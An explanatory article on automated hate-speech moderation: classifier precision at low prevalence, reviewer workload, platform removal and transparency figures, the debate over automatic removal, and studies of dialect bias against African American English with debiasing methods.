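Tonneau and colleagues addressed some of these limits in their 2026 study by using 30,000 random tweets per language from the same day and a much larger LLM. They labelled tweets by Twitter's policy, which did not protect political groups. This is probably the main reason they found a prevalence of 0.29%, compared with 0.7% in *HateDay*. Average precision for the best conventional classifier was again low, from 31% in French and 28% in Spanish down to 11% in English and 2% in Turkish.

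The change in labelling rules could affect scores as much as the choice of model. The classifier built for Nigerian Twitter had reached 30.9% in *HateDay*, whose guidelines drew partly on the definition used to label the classifier's training data. No classifier exceeded 5% on the new Nigerian sample, which was labelled according to Twitter's policy.

### Do newer models do better?

In the test by Tonneau and colleagues, GPT-5.1 reached high recall only with very low precision. This may be partly because the prompt's definition of hate included "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, while the annotators were looking for direct attacks and incitement to violence. The result also fits Sachdeva and Boudol's finding that LLMs flag comments more readily than the median person does.

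Results from other recent tests look much better, but those tests used selected posts. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on posts from the social network Bluesky. The sample combined posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled "rude", "intolerant" or "threat" with random unlabelled posts. The "intolerant" label, for discrimination against protected groups, is the closest to hate speech. Across the three labels, the four proprietary models found between 72% and 98% of the violating posts, with false positive rates of 1% to 7%. The three open-weight models did about as well. For the "intolerant" and "threat" labels, false positive rates were 0% to 2% on posts where all the human judges agreed.

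(Microsoft's content filter blocked some prompts before the model could answer, including 130 in GPT-5's intolerance test. The researchers counted each block as a correctly formatted "yes", so the results partly describe the filter.)

When hate speech is rare, differences in the false positive rate greatly affect precision, even within the range of 0% to 2%. With a recall of 80% and a prevalence of 0.29%, a false positive rate of 2% gives a precision of 10%, while a rate of 0.1% gives 70%. A small test can't measure the rate precisely enough. The study's random sample had 786 posts. If a model made no false flags on 786 harmless posts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.38% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of posts). Precision would then be 38%.

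Bluesky's moderators had applied the "intolerant" label to 202 of the 4,339,221 English text posts in the researchers' larger sample, or about one in 21,000. The true number of hateful posts is surely higher, because moderators don't see every post. Still, a model with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 43,000 posts in that sample.

In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev and Laya, two models that read written instructions as an LLM does but return a choice or a probability instead of generated text. Jev matched or beat specialised systems in several tests and generally improved when it was also given similar past decisions. But these tests also used curated collections, including OLID, HateXplain and a set of Bluesky posts in which 30% were unsafe.

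Newer LLMs may well be more precise than GPT-5.1 on random posts, but high HateCheck scores, such as GPT-6 Sol's 0.976, are weak evidence of this. Facebook's RoBERTa classifier also did very well on HateCheck, yet it ranked random English tweets badly.

### How much people would have to review

If moderators check every flagged post before anything is deleted, the share of all posts that they must review is

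share reviewed = recall × prevalence / precision

With the classifier in the first example, moderators would have to review 0.80 × 0.007 / 0.101, or 5.5%, of posts to see 80% of the hate. With real classifiers, they would have to review more to see a similar share. In *HateDay*, moderators who reviewed the highest-scoring 10% of tweets would see 70% to 90% of the hate in most samples, but only 40% in the Turkish sample. If they reviewed only the top 1%, they would see 20% to 40% in most samples.

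Reviewing 10% of a day's tweets would mean reading 19,300 tweets from Kenya or 5.1 million in English. At 100 tweets an hour, a moderator can read 800 in an eight-hour day, so the English tweets would take about 6,400 moderators, or 19,000 if three people checked each tweet.

Platforms can shorten the queue with a second model. Digital Applied (2026), an industry guide, describes systems in which filters that need little compute clear most posts, an LLM classifies the ambiguous remainder, and people handle the hardest cases. The first stage raises the prevalence of hate among the posts that reach the second. Suppose it passes on 10% of posts and keeps 80% of the hateful ones. Of 100,000 posts at a prevalence of 0.7%, the LLM then receives 10,000, of which 560 (5.6%) are hateful. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, it flags 504 hateful posts and 472 harmless ones, so its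 precision is 52%, compared with about 11% without the first stage. The real gain would be smaller, because the harmless posts that reach the LLM are those that most resemble hate. The LLM also can't recover the 140 hateful posts that the first stage discarded.

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a queue that also takes account of how many people see a post. Moderators work through tweets in order of

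priority = hatefulness score × log(1 + engagement)

where engagement is the number of likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. This shifts their effort toward tweets with an audience. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in that time, and the top 11% received 80% of the total. The table shows how many moderators the eight languages would need together, and the yearly wage bill as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

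| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators | Cost, all eight languages | Cost, English only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% | 1.3% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% | 8.2% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% | 2.7% |

With the number of moderators X (formerly Twitter) reported in 2023 and three reviewers per tweet, the system would prevent an average of only 24.5% of engagement with hate across the six languages with reported staffing. The figure would be close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

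The researchers conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources rather than because of technical limits. They compare the cost of moderating English with the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, 10% of global turnover. The comparison shows that a platform could afford the work, although it should expect to pay much less than the maximum fine.

Two assumptions make the simulated results better than real ones would be. The simulation assumes that reviewers remove every hateful tweet they see, even though trained annotators in the same study agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50). It also ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that engagement as prevented, although it would already have happened. The estimate therefore holds only if early engagement is a good guide to later engagement. The costs include wages but not management,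 training or software.

Human decisions can be contentious too. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined five years of moderation records from 24 Reddit communities and found disputes in about one in seven cases. Moderators frequently reversed automated removals, and did so more often as they gained experience. But platforms may soon have fewer experienced reviewers. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that many of the people who helped train moderation models seem likely to lose their jobs to those models.

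### What platforms remove and what they disclose

Twitter removed little of the hate in the sample. When Tonneau and colleagues checked the tweets again after five months, 20.4% of the hateful ones had disappeared. That figure overstates enforcement because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 8.6% of them. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely. For hate speech, the difference was between 0.2 and 2.8 points, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for.

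Tweets that all three annotators had labelled hateful disappeared no more often than tweets that only one had, so ambiguity doesn't explain why so few disappeared. Twitter changed owners about a month into the five-month period, but most removals would normally happen in that first month, while the earlier moderation team was still in place.

Outsiders rarely have the data for an audit like this one, so they depend on what platforms publish. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to report on their automated moderation every year, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must report twice a year, break these indicators down by official EU language, and state how many moderators work in each language. X's moderator numbers in the simulation came from one of these reports.

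The Act itself doesn't specify how to calculate an error rate, and the choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose that a platform automatically removed everything that the classifier in the first example flagged, at a prevalence of 0.7%. It could truthfully report any of these:

| Possible "error rate" | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong decisions among all posts | (4,965 + 140) / 100,000 | 5.1% |
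| Harmless posts that it removed | 4,965 / 99,300 | 5% |
| Hateful posts that it missed | 140 / 700 | 20% |
| Removals that were mistakes | 4,965 / 5,525 | 90% |
| Removals reversed on appeal, if 5% of wrongly affected users appeal and win | 248 / 5,525 | 4.5% |

A user needs the fourth figure to judge whether automatic removal is fair, and a targeted group needs the third. In each case, the other three figures look reassuring. *HateDay* notes that platforms' transparency reports either omit detailed performance figures or present them in ways that can mislead.

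Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it (York and McSherry, 2026, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*). This figure is a share of removed content, so it doesn't measure how much remained. If a platform hosts 1,000 violating posts and removes 50, of which AI found 49, it can report 98% although its AI caught less than 5% of the violating posts. Leaked documents cited by Tonneau and colleagues indicate that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

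An auditor can estimate a classifier's precision to within about five percentage points by labeling 400 randomly chosen removals. Estimating recall takes far more labeling, because the missed posts are scattered among everything the classifier passed. In the example, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would contain only about 15 hateful ones.

### The dispute over automatic removal

The Oversight Board (2024), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, observed that machines make most moderation decisions and that automation amplifies human error. In 2026, it invited comments on the use of LLMs in moderation. According to *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a study by the European civil-society organisation ECNL, platforms have been adopting LLMs for this work largely without scrutiny or transparency.

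CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, argued in its response, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, that LLMs could help platforms enforce their rules more fully, review more posts, give users better explanations, and leave moderators free for difficult cases. Older filters look for particular words, which people who spread hate know how to avoid. A model that understands coded references could catch posts that a list of slurs would miss. For example, some people use a juice-box emoji because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* gives other examples from the response, including a video that mocks the Holocaust by calculating how long it would take to bake six million pizzas, and commenters who praise Hitler as "the half moustache guy".

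The Twitter audit strengthens this case because most of the hateful tweets in it stayed online for months. The practical alternative to automation may therefore be no action at all, rather than the careful human review that critics often compare it with. A user can appeal a mistaken removal, but the people a hateful post attacks cannot undo having seen it. CyberWell still wants human oversight and expert advice on coded language, and it regards whether LLMs can interpret such language as an open question.

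The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, objects to removal without human judgement, partly because of the scale of the errors. If the classifier in the first example had automatically removed English tweets, it would have deleted about 2.5 million harmless ones in one day. York and McSherry, writing for EFF, argue that such mistakes disproportionately affect people who are already marginalised, as well as journalists and activists. They cite research on how automated removal of extremist material can destroy evidence of war crimes. Filtering also requires interpreting language and culture, which differ from place to place, so better engineering alone won't remove the errors.

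EFF also cites leaked Meta documents, according to which the company's terrorism filters wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This most plausibly means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, a precision of 23%, because deleting 77% of all harmless Arabic posts would have left little Arabic on the platform. The figure is for terrorism filters that are now several years old, but it shows that a major platform automatically deleted posts at a precision as low as those in the Twitter studies.

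EFF accepts that automation spares moderators some disturbing material and might become more accurate. It recommends that software flag and prioritise posts while people decide sensitive cases and appeals, and that companies audit their systems for bias. It also opposes laws that would in effect force platforms to automate, since a platform fined only for the hate it leaves up has a reason to remove too much.

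Both groups therefore want people involved, and much of what divides them is how bad each kind of mistake is. If removing a hateful post does an amount of good *b*, and removing a harmless one does an amount of harm *c*, automatic removal does more good than harm only when

precision > c / (b + c)

If deleting a harmless post is as bad as leaving up a hateful one, precision must exceed 50% for automatic removal to make sense. If it is only a quarter as bad, precision must exceed 20%. At a precision of 10%, automatic removal makes sense only if leaving up one hateful post is at least nine times as bad as deleting one harmless post. Someone who wants to protect evidence of war crimes will probably reject that ratio, while someone concerned about calls for violence might accept it. The formula also treats all harmless posts alike, but a rule that mostly deletes one group's posts is unfair even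 if it does more good than harm overall.

On these figures, neither the public classifiers nor GPT-5.1 with its short prompt is accurate enough to remove hate speech in general without human review. A platform could justify automatic removal for a narrow category, such as explicit calls to kill members of a group, if it first checked a random sample of the posts its system would delete. This check is needed even for explicit phrases. When Tonneau and colleagues searched the full day of tweets for nine such phrases, including "kill all jews" and "exterminate muslims", only 5 of the 90 matches were real calls for violence.

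## Dialect bias

Classifiers make more mistakes on some people's posts than on others'. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English (AAE) means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API gave the AAE sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the other sentence 6%.

A classifier has dialect bias if its error rates differ between dialects for posts that are equally hateful or equally harmless. The main studies compare African American English (AAE) with the English more typical of white Americans, which they call white-aligned English. Most date from 2019 to 2022 and tested models older than today's LLMs.

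### Flagging rates, false positive rates and recall

A dialect's flagging rate is the share of all its posts that the classifier flags. It depends on how much hate the posts contain as well as on the classifier's errors:

flagging rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Comparing flagging rates can therefore give a different answer from comparing errors, as in this invented example:

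| | AAE posts | Other posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hateful | 100 | 400 |
| Hateful posts flagged (recall) | 90 (90%) | 320 (80%) |
| Harmless posts flagged (false positive rate) | 495 of 9,900 (5%) | 288 of 9,600 (3%) |
| All posts flagged (flagging rate) | 585 (5.9%) | 608 (6.1%) |

The classifier flags harmless AAE posts at 1.7 times the rate of other harmless posts, and only 15% of the AAE posts it flags are hateful, compared with 53% of the other posts it flags. An audit of overall flagging rates would miss this bias, because the classifier flags a slightly smaller share of AAE posts than of other posts. It also misses twice as large a share of the hateful posts outside AAE as of those in AAE, which harms the people those posts attack, whatever dialect they write in.

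### How researchers estimate dialect

Tweets don't come with a dialect label, so researchers use a dialect estimator, a statistical model that uses a post's words to estimate how likely it is to be in a given dialect. The usual one comes from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with 59.2 million tweets from 2013 with map coordinates. They looked up the racial make-up of the census area around each tweet, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, and averaged these figures for each user.

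The model then assigns every word to one of four categories, which correspond to Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents. With the last three merged, the odds that a word belongs to the African American category are roughly

odds = r × (n + 10π) / (m + 10(1 − π))

Here r is how many times more common the word is in that category than elsewhere, π is the Black share of the population around the author, and n and m count the tweet's other words inside and outside the category. The spelling "iont", for "I don't", has an r of 931. If 20% of the author's neighbours are Black and the model has put the tweet's eight other words outside the category, the odds that it puts "iont" inside are 931 × 2/16, or 116 to 1. The model goes through all the words 300 times, re-estimating r as it goes. A tweet's AAE score is the average share of its words in the African American category, and researchers usually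 count a tweet as AAE if the score is above 0.8.

The categories match what linguists know about AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the African American category as elsewhere. Authors with high scores for that category also used AAE grammar far more often than authors with high white-aligned scores. They used "be" for habitual actions ("I be tripping") 12 times as often and "done" for completed actions 9 times as often.

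The estimator can still misjudge individual tweets. If all of a tweet's words are equally common in every category, r is 1 throughout and the score is the Black share of the population around the author. "Good morning" from a 90% Black neighbourhood would then count as AAE. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, acknowledge that a high score can come from the location or the words. One of the high-scoring tweets in *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reads only "Smh" ("shaking my head") and has a score of 0.90.

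For tweets without a location, the model starts by weighting the categories equally and relies only on the words. But the words it associates most strongly with AAE include disguised profanity, such as "axx" and "bxtch", so swearing can make a tweet look like AAE. The score doesn't establish an author's race, because many African Americans do not use AAE or use it only in some settings, and some people who are not Black imitate it. Conclusions about dialect also don't apply directly to cities. Lwowski and colleagues found that false positive rates in different cities did not follow the share of Black residents.

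Dialect can distort a study of hate speech before any hate-speech classifier runs, because researchers often use software to discard posts that are not in English. Blodgett and colleagues tested a popular language identifier, langid.py, on tweets from 2014. It classified 96.8% of strongly white-aligned tweets as English but only 80.1% of strongly African-American English (AAE) ones. Adding their own model's scores raised the figures to 99.9% and 99.5%.

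### Flagging rates in five datasets

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained the same kind of word-count classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They ran each classifier on 1.1 million tweets by people who, according to the estimator, mostly used AAE, and 14.5 million by people who mostly used white-aligned English.

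The five training sets included the Davidson dataset and the Founta dataset, which has about 100,000 tweets that crowd workers labelled hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The other three were a collection by Waseem and Hovy, a version that Waseem extended and had feminist and anti-racist activists label, and a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues.

Vocabulary could explain some of the difference in flagging. The n-word in its "-a" spelling appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "bitch" appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words. The last three columns show the AAE flagging rate divided by the white-aligned rate, so 1.0 means no gap.

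| Training data and label | AAE tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, tweets with the n-word | Ratio, tweets with "bitch" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
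| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta: hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

All five classifiers, including the one trained on the activists' labels, flagged AAE tweets more often. The exception was the racism label, which the two Waseem classifiers applied to at most 0.3% of tweets in either group. Comparing only tweets that contained the same keyword narrowed most of the gaps and closed or reversed a few.

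A classifier can still harm AAE speakers when the gap closes. The Founta classifier labelled more than 90% of tweets containing the n-word as hate in both groups. African Americans typically use the "-a" spelling without hostility, so treating both groups identically produces many more false positives in AAE, where the word is common. Based on the published rates, tweets containing this word account for about 1.9 points of the 5-percentage-point difference between 11.1% and 6.1%.

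How researchers collect tweets contributes to the problem. Davidson and colleagues point out that some terms in the Hatebase list are common in AAE, so a search for them brings in many AAE tweets, most of which contain a word that annotators consider offensive. The resulting training data contains very little harmless AAE.

### Labels and errors

Sap and colleagues examined the labels in two datasets. In the Davidson dataset, a tweet's AAE score correlated at 0.42 with the "offensive" label and −0.06 with "hate speech". In the Founta dataset, it correlated at 0.36 with "abusive" and 0.14 with "hateful". The correlation with "hateful" fell to 0.05 when they left out tweets containing the n-word, but no single word explained the other correlations.

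They then trained a pre-BERT neural network on each dataset. Each row shows how often the network gave a label to tweets that the annotators had labeled differently.

| Training data and wrong label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson: offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson: hate | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| Davidson: neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta: abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
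| Founta: hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta: normal | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The false positive rates for "offensive" and "abusive" were five to six times as high for AAE tweets as for white-aligned ones. For the Davidson hate label, the rate was higher for white-aligned tweets. False positives in the "neither" and "normal" rows are misses, meaning tweets that belonged in another category. These were more common for white-aligned tweets, although those in the Founta data include missed spam. Overall accuracy would not have shown these differences. The Davidson network classified 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned tweets correctly, because annotators had labeled nearly all the AAE tweets offensive and the network usually gave them the same label.

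The 46.3% figure is imprecise for the same reason. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the dataset the same way and found only 49 AAE tweets in the test set that annotators had not labelled as hateful or offensive. With about fifty tweets, the margin of error is around 14 percentage points either way, which still leaves a large gap.

Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators would judge the tweets differently if they knew more about the author, using 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. One group of crowd workers saw only the text. Another also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third was told the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

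| Question | Text only | With dialect | With race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could this be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

On an average that counted "maybe" as half, all of these reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on "offensive to you".

The experiment shows that labels depend on what annotators know, but besides naming a dialect, the instructions told workers that the n-word and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE. Some workers may have learned something new, while others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted or tried not to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white. In a later survey, Sap and colleagues found that annotators' beliefs also affect such ratings.

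### From "flagged more" to "biased"

Many of these results are flagging rates, and it takes several steps to get from them to a claim of bias:

1. The classifier flags AAE tweets more often than white-aligned tweets.
2. AAE tweets are not hateful or offensive more often than white-aligned tweets.
3. So the classifier flags harmless AAE tweets at a higher rate than harmless white-aligned tweets.
4. That is a difference in error rates between dialects for equally harmless posts, which is dialect bias.

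The first step is well established for the older classifiers, but the second is an assumption, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Davidson and colleagues concede that their results could reflect real differences in how much abuse the two sets of tweets contain, because nobody had labelled those tweets for abuse. The estimator might make this worse by selecting tweets with the same swear words that lead annotators to label a tweet as abusive.

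A real difference in how often tweets are hateful is unlikely to explain most of the gap in hate labels. The Davidson classifier labelled 4.9% of AAE tweets and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets as hate. If its error rates were the same in both dialects, the share of hateful tweets would have to be at least three percentage points higher in AAE. *HateDay* found that only 0.5% of random American tweets were hateful, so the rate in AAE tweets would have to be at least six times the national rate. For the Founta classifier, which had a five-point gap, it would have to be at least ten times. The *HateDay* tweets are from 2022 and the others from 2013, but the rate would have to have changed enormously between those years to account for this. Davidson and colleagues also expected hate speech to be more common in the white-aligned tweets, since African Americans are often the targets of racist speech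 by white people.

The same low prevalence supports the third step, because it limits how much of the gap in flagging could come from the classifier catching more of the hate in AAE tweets. If 0.5% of tweets in each group are hateful, catching all of the hate in AAE tweets and none in the others would add only half a percentage point to the gap.

For offensive language, the second premise is much weaker. The n-word and "bitch" are both more common in the AAE tweets. If any profanity is offensive under a dataset's rule, a higher flagging rate for AAE can be correct, and any unfairness comes from the rule. People who think "offensive" should mean "likely to offend the people it reaches" will count many of the same flags as errors, because "his ass" doesn't offend people who use the expression.

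The false positive rates that Sap and colleagues measured do not depend on the second premise, because they cover only tweets that annotators had judged harmless. Those judgements may be unfair to AAE, but Xia and colleagues argue that this would make the true gap larger. In the Founta test set, 71 of every 100 AAE tweets carried a hateful or abusive label. Their standard classifier wrongly flagged about 21% of the 29 harmless ones, or 6, as abusive. If annotators had mislabelled 9 of the 71, and the classifier, having learned from similar labels, flagged 8 of those 9, the true false positive rate would be 14 out of 38, or 37%.

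In a check that didn't use the dialect estimator, Sap and colleagues ran their networks on 5.4 million tweets by survey participants who had stated their race. The Davidson network gave the "offensive" label an average probability of 20.0% for tweets by African American authors and 13.5% for tweets by white authors. When the estimator sorted the tweets, the figures were 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. The estimator therefore can't be the only source of the gap. The gap is smaller by race than by dialect, as expected, because many African Americans tweet in other varieties of English. These tweets also had no labels for offensiveness, so this comparison still depends on the second premise.

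Comparing sentences that have the same meaning in different dialects can reveal bias without the estimator or any assumption about how much hate each dialect contains. If "I saw him yesterday" is harmless, so is its AAE equivalent, and if a classifier scores them very differently, at least one score must be wrong. But a few pairs can't show how often such errors occur in ordinary posts.

### Grammar or word choice

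A classifier might react to AAE grammar, such as "they walking too fast", or only to particular words. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022), Harris, Halevy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on the Davidson and Founta datasets and ran both models on 50,000 tweets with an AAE score of at least 0.9. To test word choice, they replaced each swear word in about 6,000 tweets with a milder word of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". To test grammar, they searched the 50,000 tweets using lists of typical AAE words and phrases.

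| Tweets | Davidson model: offensive | Davidson model: hate | Founta model: abusive | Founta model: hate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 50,000 AAE tweets | 28.5% | 0.9% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| With swear words, original | 96.2% | 2.5% | 67.8% | 27.9% |
| With swear words replaced | 64.1% | 1.9% | 51.0% | 5.5% |
| With auxiliaries such as "finna" or "we was" | 28.3% | 1.0% | 20.7% | 5.6% |
| With aspect markers such as "he be" | 27.9% | 0.7% | 21.5% | 5.3% |
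| With preverbal markers such as "ain't" | 28.7% | 0.6% | 21.7% | 5.5% |

Replacing swear words cut the Founta model's hate flags by four fifths and the Davidson model's offensive flags by a third. Tweets with AAE grammar got almost the same labels as AAE tweets in general. (A fourth grammar category, which included double negatives, had only 138 tweets.)

The evidence that word choice affects classification is stronger than the evidence that grammar has no effect. All 50,000 tweets were strongly AAE, so the test compared AAE tweets only with each other. It could miss an effect of grammar that appears only when a sentence is compared with its equivalent in white-aligned English. Harris and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

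The replacements were imperfect too. In a check of 50 rewritten tweets, 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Replacing "bitches" with "people" may also remove a real insult to women, in which case a drop in flags would be correct. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the swear-word test in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and confirmed the direction of the effect, but found that its size depended heavily on the replacement words chosen.

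Topic modelling also suggests that vocabulary contributes to the bias. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, sorted the language of 75,023 Founta tweets into 30 topics. Two were especially common in tweets labelled hateful or abusive. One consisted of cursing typical of AAE and accounted for more than half the words in an abusive tweet with an AAE score of 0.8. Its typical tweets included a fond complaint about Mississippi that used "ass" as an intensifier. The other mixed personal attacks, angry outbursts and pornography, and became less common as the AAE score rose. Most topics had little connection with dialect.

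### Attempts to remove the bias

Adversarial training tries to stop a classifier from using dialect at all. Xia and colleagues built a network in three parts: an encoder that turns a tweet into numbers, a classifier that predicts the hate-speech label from those numbers, and an adversary that predicts from the same numbers whether the tweet is AAE. They trained the encoder and classifier in the usual way first. Then they alternated between training the adversary to recognise AAE and training the other two parts to minimise

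0.05 × (error on the hate-speech label) + 0.95 × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50:50)

The second term trains the encoder to hide the dialect, so that the adversary can predict it no better than chance. On the Founta dataset, the share of harmless AAE tweets that the classifier labeled abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. On the Davidson dataset, the share labeled offensive rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, though this result is again based on very few harmless AAE tweets.

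The adversary's accuracy fell by at most ten percentage points, so the encoder's output still contained a good deal of information about dialect. When the researchers continued training to remove more of it, the hate-speech classifier's accuracy fell sharply. The words that identify AAE overlap with those that predict the annotators' labels, so the network can't discard information about dialect without also losing some that predicts the labels.

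In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues compared several other debiasing methods on the Founta dataset, using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They merged the hateful and abusive labels into one "toxic" label.

In debiased training, a small model predicts the label from the dialect scores alone, while RoBERTa trains alongside it on the text. The two make a joint prediction, so RoBERTa gains little from learning what the dialect scores already predict. After training, the researchers discard the small model and use only RoBERTa.

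Data filtering removes training tweets that might teach the classifier a shortcut. One method, AFLite, drops tweets that simple models classify correctly. Another tracks a model's confidence in each tweet's label during training and keeps only the third with the lowest confidence. Both methods remove easy tweets on the assumption that they are often easy because one conspicuous word reveals the label.

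Relabelling changes the training labels instead. The researchers used GPT-3 to rewrite toxic AAE tweets in white-aligned English and ran a classifier on the results. If the classifier labelled the rewritten tweet harmless, they changed the original's label to harmless as well. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 tweets (12%). Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% on average.

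They tested every version on AAE tweets from the Founta test set and on 12,000 tweets by survey participants who had stated their race.

| Method | False positive rate on AAE | Flagged: African American authors | Flagged: white authors | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No debiasing | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.4 |
| Debiased training | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 5.1 |
| AFLite filtering | 16.8% | 11.6% | 7.3% | 4.3 |
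| Hardest third only | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 5.3 |
| Random third only | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 5.0 |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 3.7 |

Relabelling did best on both measures. Training on the hardest third lowered false positives on AAE but left the gap between authors almost unchanged, perhaps because the classifier flagged fewer tweets from everyone. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues give the false positive rate for other dialects, so the false positive column can't be used to check this. Small differences in the last column mean little, since training on a random third moved the gap by 0.4 points. If African American participants tweeted as much as the rest, they wrote only about 1,100 of the 12,000 tweets.

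The results suggest that debiasing left so much of the gap because most of the methods treated the annotators' labels as correct, even though some of the bias was in those labels. A method that makes a classifier ignore dialect still rewards it for flagging the "-ass" suffix if annotators marked the suffix as abusive. The test labels are biased too, so if 12 of 100 AAE tweets labelled "toxic" are harmless, a classifier that correctly passes them is marked wrong 12 times. Relabelling lowered F1 from 92.3% to 91.6%, but Zhou and colleagues warn that a model may score higher by reproducing the bias in the test labels.

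Zero may also be the wrong target for the gap between the two groups, because the survey participants' tweets had no toxicity labels and the researchers had to assume that toxic language was equally common in both. Zhou and colleagues do not recommend their relabelling method for real use, since GPT-3's training data probably included little of many varieties of AAE and the model can introduce toxic language itself. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets.

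### Commercial services and language models

Sap and colleagues also tested Perspective API in December 2018. Its toxicity score correlated with the AAE score at 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, but only 0.06 in a random sample of 100,000 tweets. The higher correlations come from datasets in which researchers had deliberately gathered offensive words. In the random sample, dialect explained very little of the variation in scores, though an average over mostly innocuous tweets can hide serious errors on the few that contain a word like "ass".

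In a more recent audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to Perspective API and to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate. They flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as too many reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, though OpenAI and Amazon did slightly better than the rest. These findings concern the topics and words in posts, so they are only indirect evidence about dialect. A service that flags reclaimed slurs will wrongly flag many AAE posts, but the audit's main findings don't show how the services treat AAE posts without such slurs.

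Ghimire tested toxic-bert, an openly available model, for dialect bias. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for 10,000 AAE tweets and 0.15 for 10,000 white-aligned ones, and the average score for identity hate was almost nine times as high for AAE. The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets produced most of the difference in averages. Ghimire then calculated false positive rates by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so every flagged tweet counted as an error. These rates therefore measure only how often the model flagged each group of tweets, and comparing them has the same weakness as the comparisons from 2019. The model's developers now recommend a successor, which Ghimire did not test.

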